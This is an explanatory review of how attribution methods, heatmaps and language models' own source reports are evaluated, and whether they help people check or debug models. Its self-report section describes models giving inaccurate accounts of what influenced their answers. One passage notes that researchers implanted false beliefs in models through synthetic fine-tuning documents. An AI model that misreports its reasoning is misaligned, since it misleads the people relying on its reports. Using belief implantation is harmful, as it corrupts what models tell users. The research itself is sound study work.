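Companies rarely publish their pretraining data, so researchers usually can't check whether a model has seen a passage before. With fine-tuning, they control part of what the model has seen. After fine-tuning, accuracy without any passages in the prompt rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen, so the models clearly learned something from the training.

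What the models learned is less certain. Trinh and colleagues say the questions and answers in the last test came from the fine-tuning data, so the models may have memorised answers instead of learning facts from the documents. The models also answered about half the questions correctly before fine-tuning, so they may already have learned some of the material in the "new" passages.

Fine-tuning also presents facts differently from pretraining. Trinh and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters for three passes over a narrow collection of documents, whereas a model in pretraining may see a fact in many different texts. A document's framing can matter too. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers implanted false facts by fine-tuning models on synthetic documents. Adding an instruction to pretend that the content was true completely prevented the models from adopting the most egregious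 falsehoods. Trinh and colleagues suggest repeating their tests with other fine-tuning methods and settings.

The problem doesn't depend on fine-tuning, because removing a passage from the prompt can't remove knowledge from the weights, however it got there. But the effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary chatbots than in this experiment.

### Why removal tests don't reveal the problem

The top-k drop and the LDS both measure what happens when text is removed. The model that learned the moon's diameter in training gives the same answer without the astronomy page, so a heatmap that leaves that page blank correctly predicts the effect of removing it. The heatmap can therefore get an excellent LDS without marking the only page that supports the answer.

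These measures also favour methods that themselves work by removing text, such as AttriBoT and ContextCite. On three standard datasets, ContextCite had an LDS between 0.77 and 0.97, while TokenShapley, which relies on internal activity, had between 0.11 and 0.56. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly after fine-tuning, while the other three methods' scores shifted down.

Stability alone doesn't make TokenShapley the better method, because on Llama its top passage was often one the model didn't need. Removing that passage took away only 6% of the accuracy the model had gained from the full set. Trinh and colleagues' BCS also works by removing passages, but they avoid part of the problem by calculating it on the model that hasn't learned the documents. Most users don't have such a model to compare with.

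### Changing the fact, or looking inside the model

A user can learn more by changing the fact in a passage than by deleting it. If the user changes the diameter on the astronomy page to 4,475 kilometers and the answer changes to match, the model uses the page even though it didn't need it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, using questions that Llama 3.1 8B could answer from memory. When the passage agreed with its memory, the model gave the shared answer to 119 of 120 questions. When the passage contradicted its memory, the model followed the passage on 75 questions and its memory on 37.

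Yu and colleagues point out that this still doesn't reveal where the original answer came from. When the passage and the model's memory agree, the model may have used either or both, even if it follows the passage when they conflict. They also looked for signs in a model's internal activity that a text had been in its training data. In five small models, their signal separated training texts from others with a score of 0.505 to 0.510, where 0.5 is chance.

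In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to detect whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. Only one source was available in each example, because the prompt either omitted a name the model could recall or contained a name it couldn't. The classifier reached an F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only the text of the prompts reached about 0.65, so wording alone explains only part of the result.

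When a passage contained an answer that the model also knew, the classifier attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. A removal score will often be low for such questions, because the model could answer without the passage. Both results can be correct if the model reads the answer from the passage but could have recalled it. However, nobody knows the right label when both sources are available, so the 87.1% may partly reflect how the classifier treats cases unlike its training examples. Its accuracy fell to 72% when the answer appeared in an unrelated passage, so it partly responds to the answer's words being in the prompt.

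### Asking the model

Users can also ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four models to report the source of their answers as either "context" or "knowledge". Given a document that names Paris as the capital of France, the models typically answered "Paris" and reported "context". Given an irrelevant document, they gave the same answer and reported "knowledge".

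Afendulev and colleagues changed the stored internal activity that a model reads from as it writes, to find out what the reports depend on. Removing or replacing the part for the document after the model had answered never changed the report. But when they copied in the part for the question and answer from a run with a different document, every report switched to match that run, even though the question and answer were worded identically. The models therefore relied on a trace left from producing the answer and didn't check the document again.

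That trace may record that the document contained the answer, that the model used the document, or both. Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that such reports are generally accurate. The models usually gave the right capital even when the document was irrelevant, so by the removal test, their report of "context" was often wrong.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, compared models' reports with a removal test. They asked questions along with a piece of outside information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. They also had the model answer each question four times without it, and classified the information as follows:

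- **Influential:** the model gives the suggested answer, but does so at most once in the four runs without the suggestion.
- **Not influential:** the model doesn't give the suggested answer, or gives it in at least three of the four runs without the suggestion.
- **Unscored:** the model gives the suggested answer, and does so in exactly two of the four runs without the suggestion.

This definition ignores changes in confidence. If a suggestion raises the probability of an answer from 0.8 to 0.99, it will usually count as not influential.

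Each model was prompted to end with a line starting "RELIED ON", naming any information its answer depended on or saying "none". Zhou and colleagues scored these lines by balanced accuracy, the average of two proportions: how often a model names information that influenced its answer, and how often it leaves out information that didn't. A model that always writes "none" scores 0.5, as does one that always names everything.

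In October 2026, they tested eleven frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions with suggestions from a user. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. These are five of the eleven:

| Model | Credits influential suggestions | Credits other suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
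| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |

Nine of the eleven models credited at most 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini made the opposite mistake and credited most suggestions, whether or not they had changed its answer. The kind of information also affects which mistake a model makes. Qwen3-8B, an open model, almost never credited user suggestions, but it credited search results in 94% of the cases where they influenced its answer and 49% of the cases where they did not.

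### Training with counterfactual answers

Zhou and colleagues then trained models to report more accurately, with a method called CREDIT:

1. The model answers a question that comes with outside information, and ends with a "RELIED ON" line.
2. It answers the same question four times without the information, which shows whether the information was influential.
3. Software corrects the "RELIED ON" line to match this result and leaves the reasoning and the answer unchanged.
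4. The model trains on the corrected responses.

On a test of 105 questions, training raised the balanced accuracy of four open models from a range of 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. A fairer comparison with the frontier models uses the 1,708 questions they had answered, on which the trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81. Training Qwen3-8B on lines swapped at random between examples left it at 0.50, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format. Training the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning raised the accuracy of its reasoning to 0.74, but the accuracy of its final line stayed at 0.50.

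A much simpler rule is to attribute the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree. This works well for wrong suggestions, because a model rarely gives a particular wrong answer on its own. The rule scored 0.94 to 0.99 on these, as good as CREDIT or better. But when a suggestion is correct, the model might have given the same answer without it. On correct suggestions, the rule scored only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models, while CREDIT scored 0.72 to 0.83. CREDIT therefore helps most when the answer alone doesn't show whether the suggestion mattered.

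The trained models still mistook agreement with a piece of information for dependence on it. When Qwen3-8B's answer agreed with information that had not influenced it, the model wrongly credited that information 19% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the answer didn't agree. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of these false credits. Each included the sentence "I would not have given this answer without it", but in 48 cases the model would have given the same answer anyway.

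Better reports don't prove that a model can observe its own reasoning. A classifier that saw only the question and the suggestion predicted the suggestion's influence fairly well, scoring 0.78 where 0.5 is chance. Adding the model's own report raised the score to 0.87, so the report contained some extra information, but the model may have learned that information from patterns in which questions it tends to get wrong.

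### Where the reports still fail

The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and answers from another AI. It carried over only partly to other kinds of information. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy on answers hidden in a question's metadata rose from 0.51 to 0.75, but when Zhou and colleagues reworded the metadata, the gain shrank from 0.24 to 0.04. Accuracy on notes in the system prompt barely rose, from 0.62 to 0.63. Training on user suggestions alone lowered accuracy on search results from 0.72 to 0.53.

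The results for longer passages are more encouraging. On 200 science questions with passages arguing for a wrong answer, the untrained Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98% of cases where the passage influenced the answer, but also in 65% of cases where it didn't. Three trained versions credited it in 86% to 92% of the influential cases and 21% to 38% of the others.

Zhou and colleagues still treat running the model again without the information as the reference standard. A single extra run matched their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is optimistic because that run was one of the four used to produce the label. Rerunning takes more compute with each additional piece of information, and some pieces, such as a conversation's history, are hard to remove without changing the task. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend rerunning the model as well as using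 its own report, because users may trust a report of "none" too readily and assume the answer came purely from the model's memory. After training, Qwen3-8B still failed to credit 17% of influential user suggestions and 72% of influential system-prompt notes.

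## Do heatmaps help people predict, check or debug a model?

Even a faithful heatmap is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers test this by comparing how well people do a task with and without heatmaps. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of people's performance with image heatmaps. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 26 (55.3%) found a benefit, 14 (29.8%) found harm and 33 (70.2%) found no effect. These groups overlap because one study can find a benefit for some images and no effect for others.

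These counts don't show how large or consistent the effects were. Müller also accepted studies of any quality, and only 52.9% of the 68 reported a statistical analysis, so some studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. At least 61.8% of the studies tested laypeople, far fewer tested specialists, and 69.1% used general images that laypeople can classify easily.

### Which tasks benefit

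In some studies people had to answer a question about the model, such as what it would predict or whether it was biased. In others they had to classify the image themselves with the model's help. Heatmaps helped more often with questions about the model:

| Task | Did heatmaps help? |
|---|---|
| Name the regions that affected a prediction | yes |
| Detect a bias or a bug | mostly |
| Learn how a model tells two similar kinds of leaf apart | yes |
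| Understand why a model confuses two similar kinds of fox | no |
| Classify everyday objects | no convincing evidence |
| Classify difficult images, such as medical scans | usually not |
| Learn new categories, with heatmaps as feedback | yes |

Müller concludes in a review that heatmaps help when knowing which part of an image the model relied on is enough to solve the task. Three experiments by Colin and colleagues, which the review covers, illustrate this. In each, participants had to predict a network's output. The maps helped when the network was biased and when it classified leaves, but not when it classified foxes. In the fox experiment, the maps looked almost the same whether the network was right or wrong, because it relied on the fox either way.

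The method used to produce the heatmaps made little difference. In a study by Chu and colleagues, people estimated the ages of faces no better with heatmaps than without, and distorting the maps had no effect. The participants probably already knew that wrinkles were relevant and needed help estimating an age from them.

This explanation fits the results, but Müller developed it after seeing them and had to infer from each paper what its task required of people. A stronger test would be to predict which tasks heatmaps will help with before running the experiment.

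### When the model is wrong

The effect of a heatmap also depends on whether the model's prediction is correct. When people answered questions about the model, heatmaps usually helped more if the prediction was wrong. A strange highlight can show people that the model may fail even on an image they find easy. When people classified images, heatmaps helped only if the prediction was right, because the map then highlighted useful evidence.

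A doctor reading a scan doesn't know in advance whether the model is right. If a heatmap makes both correct and wrong predictions more convincing, the doctor may become more confident without becoming more accurate. In several of the studies in the review, people agreed with the model more often with heatmaps but performed no better. In a study by Cau and colleagues, heatmaps even made people agree more with predictions the model was unsure about and less with those it was confident about.

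Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed, easily understood heatmap highlights could lead people to accept predictions whether or not they were correct. Developers who improve how a map looks should therefore also test how often people follow wrong predictions.

### Predicting a network's output

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones and the network's decisions on them. The network had found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and detected an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of the 12 examples, but nobody saw a heatmap of the photograph they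 had to make a prediction about.

Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it amounts to less than one extra correct answer over 14 photographs. Someone who always predicted that the network would report the animal would have been right 71% of the time, because it did so for 10 of the 14 photographs. Participants had no way of knowing this, but the comparison shows how poorly they predicted the network's output even with heatmaps.

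Participants struggled mainly with the network's errors. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of the cases where it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those where it missed one. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the study to compare kinds of error.

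The maps did affect what people noticed. When asked which features the network was sensitive to, participants without maps named ones that a map could highlight, such as legs or outlines, 54.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for participants with maps. But knowing that the network responds to a horse's legs isn't enough to predict whether it will recognise a horse from another angle, or how much its score will fall if a fence hides the legs.

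### Picture or caption?

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, asked people which of two cues a network relied on more, the picture or a caption printed in it. The researchers trained networks on captioned images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. For one network, the caption always matched the picture, and for another it was always a random word. To find out which cue each network used, the researchers tested it on images without captions. If it remained accurate, it was relying on the picture.

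Fifty online workers then looked at Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad heatmaps for one of these two networks. In each task they saw four images with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were highly confident in about the same proportion of their wrong answers as their right ones. Whenever one method led people to the correct answer, the other didn't.

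The network trained with matching captions relied mainly on the picture of the cab, but people who saw its maps wrongly thought the caption was more important. Printed letters have many sharp edges, which may make them stand out in these maps.

Kim and colleagues used the experiment to argue for their own method, TCAV, which doesn't produce a heatmap. The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and the software finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from random pictures. It then calculates the proportion of zebra images whose zebra score would rise with a small step in that direction. The user gets one number for the whole class instead of inspecting a map for every image, but has to think of the concept first.

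Müller found 25 studies that compared heatmaps with extended versions of them or with other kinds of explanation, and heatmaps did worse in 76% of them. Müller notes that researchers often design such studies to show the strengths of a new method. The figure therefore probably makes heatmaps look worse than they are. This bias is less likely to affect the caption experiment's comparison with guessing, but that experiment covered only two networks and three kinds of object, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

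### Ratings of trust

Some studies ask people what they think of a heatmap without testing what they can do with it. In their 2026 paper on adversarial training, Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from a normal network, an adversarially trained one, and a third that combined adversarial training with a filter that smooths the network's internal feature maps. The students rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about whether the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision and one about whether they trusted the classification:

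| Network | Enough information | Trust | Accuracy on small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% |
| Adversarially trained, with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% |

The students preferred the tidier maps. When they saw all three side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand. They had the least trust, though, in the classifications of the network that was most accurate on ordinary images. They were rating single classifications, so they weren't necessarily wrong, but their trust evidently didn't match the networks' overall accuracy. The study didn't test whether they could predict an output or find an error.

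Highlighted words can have a similar effect. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive reviews with help from a simple classifier. Highlights increased people's trust in the classifier's predictions even when the highlighted words were random. Highlights alone improved people's judgments slightly, while showing people the predicted label helped much more.

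Explanations can also lower trust. Springer and Whittaker tested a system that predicted the emotional tone of users' writing and highlighted the words it relied on. Its predictions were accurate, but users were disappointed to find that it added up scores for single words and ignored context. The highlights showed them how the system worked but didn't help them judge how often it would be right.

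These text systems were far simpler than a modern language model. A lawyer who sees two shaded sentences in a contract next to a chatbot's answer may be just as ready to trust the shading, but the answer's fluency could also affect how much they trust it. An experiment to test this would have to show lawyers some wrong answers and some random shading, and count how often they caught the errors.

### Shortcuts that heatmaps have exposed

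Many people use heatmaps to look for shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, tested this use with a classifier trained on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. Participants said whether they trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, and again after seeing the same predictions with heatmaps. Fewer trusted it once the heatmaps showed that it relied on the snow. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that this was an easy test, because the classifier had only two classes and an obvious bias.

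In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The networks' average AUC was 85%, meaning that a network gave a random melanoma a higher melanoma score than a random mole about 85% of the time. Two networks with the same AUC disagreed about one image of a melanoma. One correctly predicted melanoma with 0.999 confidence. The other predicted a mole with 0.996 confidence, and its Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph.

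The maps were useful because they showed a difference that the AUC couldn't have revealed. They came from two very different methods, which makes a flaw in one method a less likely explanation. But Young and colleagues inferred the shortcut from the maps and didn't report covering the corners to see whether the prediction changed. That test would have taken one more run of the network and given much stronger evidence.

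On a larger scale, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, used heatmaps to help people find shortcuts that nobody had planted. They started from an adversarially trained network and selected the five internal features that contributed most to each of 232 classes. For each of these 1,160 features, five online workers saw:

- the five images that activated it most,
- heatmaps of where it was active, and
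- versions of the images that software had altered to activate it even more.

The workers decided whether the feature responded to the main object, to a separate object or to the background. A majority placed 160 of the features outside the main object, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one such feature. Singla and Feizi then tested whether an ordinary network relied on such regions. For the class "drake", adding noise to the regions outside the bird lowered accuracy by more than 40%, while adding noise to the bird lowered it by less than 5%.

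This is good evidence that people can find unknown shortcuts with the help of heatmaps. But the workers saw maps of internal features, which are easier to interpret than one map of a whole prediction. The researchers also didn't test how well the workers would have done without the maps. The altered images were sometimes essential. One heatmap covered both a cougar and wires, and only the altered image, in which more wires appeared, showed that the feature responded to wires.

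In interviews by Balayn and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, AI experts said they used heatmaps to form and test ideas about what a model relied on. But some stopped looking after finding one apparent problem in a few images, so they could have missed other problems.

### Would people reject the model?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether people act on a model's shortcut when they can see it. In the part of the study without participants, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had learned the backgrounds. Fifteen heatmap methods emphasized the background.

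They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
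| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most testers noticed that the maps for the background model didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they saw that it named the wrong breeds. The heatmaps would have helped little with that problem, since in the birds-and-dogs experiment the map for a training image looked much the same whether its label was right or wrong. All the testers saw heatmaps, so the study doesn't show how they would have rated the background model without them. People may also rely more on heatmaps when they can't judge the predictions themselves.

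### Shortcuts nobody has mentioned

In practice, developers don't know in advance which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore compared known and unknown shortcuts. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class.

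To confirm that a network had learned the tag, they took images it hadn't assigned to the tagged class, added the tag, and counted how often it switched to that class. A network relied on the tag if it switched more than 85% of the time and ignored it if it switched less than 10% of the time. They then measured how closely the heatmaps of tagged images resembled a picture in which only the tag was coloured, using SSIM, for which 1 means identical:

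| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps picked out the tag when a network relied on it, but they also resembled the tag-only picture when a network ignored the tag. On the dogs, the gradient maps of the network that ignored the tag matched that picture even better. SSIM may exaggerate the similarity, since most of the tag-only picture is blank and any mostly blank map will partly match it. Still, a map that highlights the tag isn't enough to conclude that the network relies on it. A direct test is to add the tag to other images, as the researchers did to check their networks.

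No method reliably revealed the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there. A heatmap would show colour on the background or the dog, but nothing that indicates blur.

For unknown shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues assumed that the user has only images without the tag. They compared the maps that a network with the shortcut and one without it produced for these images, and concluded that the maps wouldn't alert a user. Their results only partly support this. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which the paper treats as weak, so the two networks' maps did differ. But a user normally has no shortcut-free network to compare with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations for this purpose and argues that some may be effective. User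 studies are still necessary, because such a score can't show whether a person would notice the problem.

In their own user study, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. Some had heard about possible shortcuts beforehand and others hadn't. Each saw the predictions alone or with one kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Shortcut network, not warned | Shortcut network, warned |
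|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without explanations, people who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts gave both networks a median rating of 4. With heatmaps, the median for the shortcut network was 3. Müller counts the lower rating as a benefit, whereas Adebayo and colleagues count it as a failure because people didn't reject the network. Both descriptions fit the data, but a 3 is an undecided answer, and a hospital has to decide whether to use a model. Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results tended to reject the network.

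People who saw the ranking of training images gave both networks a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned, so the ranking didn't help them tell the networks apart. The ranking can find more images with the tag if the user starts from a test image that contains it, but the user must already suspect the tag. Heatmaps have the same limitation. Adebayo and colleagues advise testing a suspected shortcut on images that contain it and computing the heatmap for the class the shortcut is supposed to favour.

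### Evidence from medicine

Six of the studies in Müller's review used medical images. Experts' diagnoses usually weren't more accurate with heatmaps than without explanations. Jungmann and colleagues found no improvement from heatmaps alone, but accuracy improved when doctors also saw the model's prediction and confidence. That improvement could have come from the prediction and confidence rather than the heatmaps.

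In a study by Sayres and colleagues on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, heatmaps improved doctors' accuracy when the disease was present and reduced it when the eye was healthy. Doctors may take colour on a healthy retina as a sign of disease. This trade-off matters most in screening, where few people are ill. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and heatmaps raise the share of sick patients doctors detect from 80% to 90% but also raise the rate of false alarms among healthy patients from 5% to 10%. Doctors would then detect 10 more sick patients and wrongly diagnose 45 more healthy ones.

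How a heatmap is displayed can also matter. Famiglini and colleagues tested radiologists looking for bone fractures. More experienced radiologists did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with ordinary heatmaps than with a version that used red and blue for the presence and absence of a fracture.

### Agreement with experts

Researchers can measure how much of a heatmap falls inside a radiologist's outline of the diseased area. This overlap measures only the heatmap's plausibility. For the pneumonia model that relies on a hospital's metal mark, a faithful heatmap would not overlap the outline.

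A map can also match an expert's judgment by accident. Doctors check the border of a mole for signs of melanoma. Young and colleagues warn that a map that only traces edges will highlight the same border and look clinically meaningful, even if it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. They add that a map that highlights the mole doesn't justify believing that the network has learned sound medical reasoning. Yet they chose KernelSHAP partly because an earlier study found that Shapley explanations agreed with human ones better than two other methods did, which is evidence that the method is plausible but not that it is faithful to the model.

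An explanation can be most useful when it disagrees with experts. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The model also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, so the high score helped to explain an error. This result would have counted against TCAV in a test that rewards agreement with doctors.

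Once other tests have shown that a heatmap is faithful to the model, its overlap with an expert's outline shows whether the model uses the part of the image that a doctor would use. But overlap is a poor guide to whether the map will help people. According to Müller, the results of user studies typically don't match automatic scores, whether those scores measure similarity to regions that humans choose or faithfulness to the model.

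### How people misread the colours

The most common mistake is to treat the location of a highlight as the reason for the prediction. A red patch on a lung could mean that the model detected cloudy tissue or a tube doctors inserted to treat the disease. In Young and colleagues' study, all 30 networks misclassified one mole as melanoma, and the Grad-CAM map covered almost the entire mole. A dermatologist couldn't tell from this map whether the networks relied on its colour, border or texture. A user can distinguish between such explanations by changing one property at a time, such as altering the colour while keeping the shape.

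People also tend to assume that a model is right if it relied on a sensible part of the image. This is a mistake, because a model has to rely on the part showing a fox whether it identifies the species correctly or confuses it with another. Balayn and colleagues found that people also make the reverse mistake, considering highlighted features relevant when the prediction was correct and irrelevant when it was wrong. But a model can reach a correct answer through a shortcut, or use relevant features and still be wrong.

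Blank regions can also mislead, because redundant evidence can score zero, as earlier examples showed. Alqaraawi and colleagues mention contrast and lighting as properties that can affect the output but that a map can't assign to particular pixels. Their participants mentioned colour and background less often when they had heatmaps, so the maps may have drawn attention away from such causes. The type of X-ray scanner could be another such cause, because it can affect the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on it.

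Maps of missed objects are particularly easy to misread. When the network in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study failed to detect an animal, its heatmap usually showed very little, so users couldn't learn from it which missing feature would have changed the decision. A developer can look for that feature by editing the photograph, for example by brightening it or removing whatever hides the animal's legs, and running the network again.
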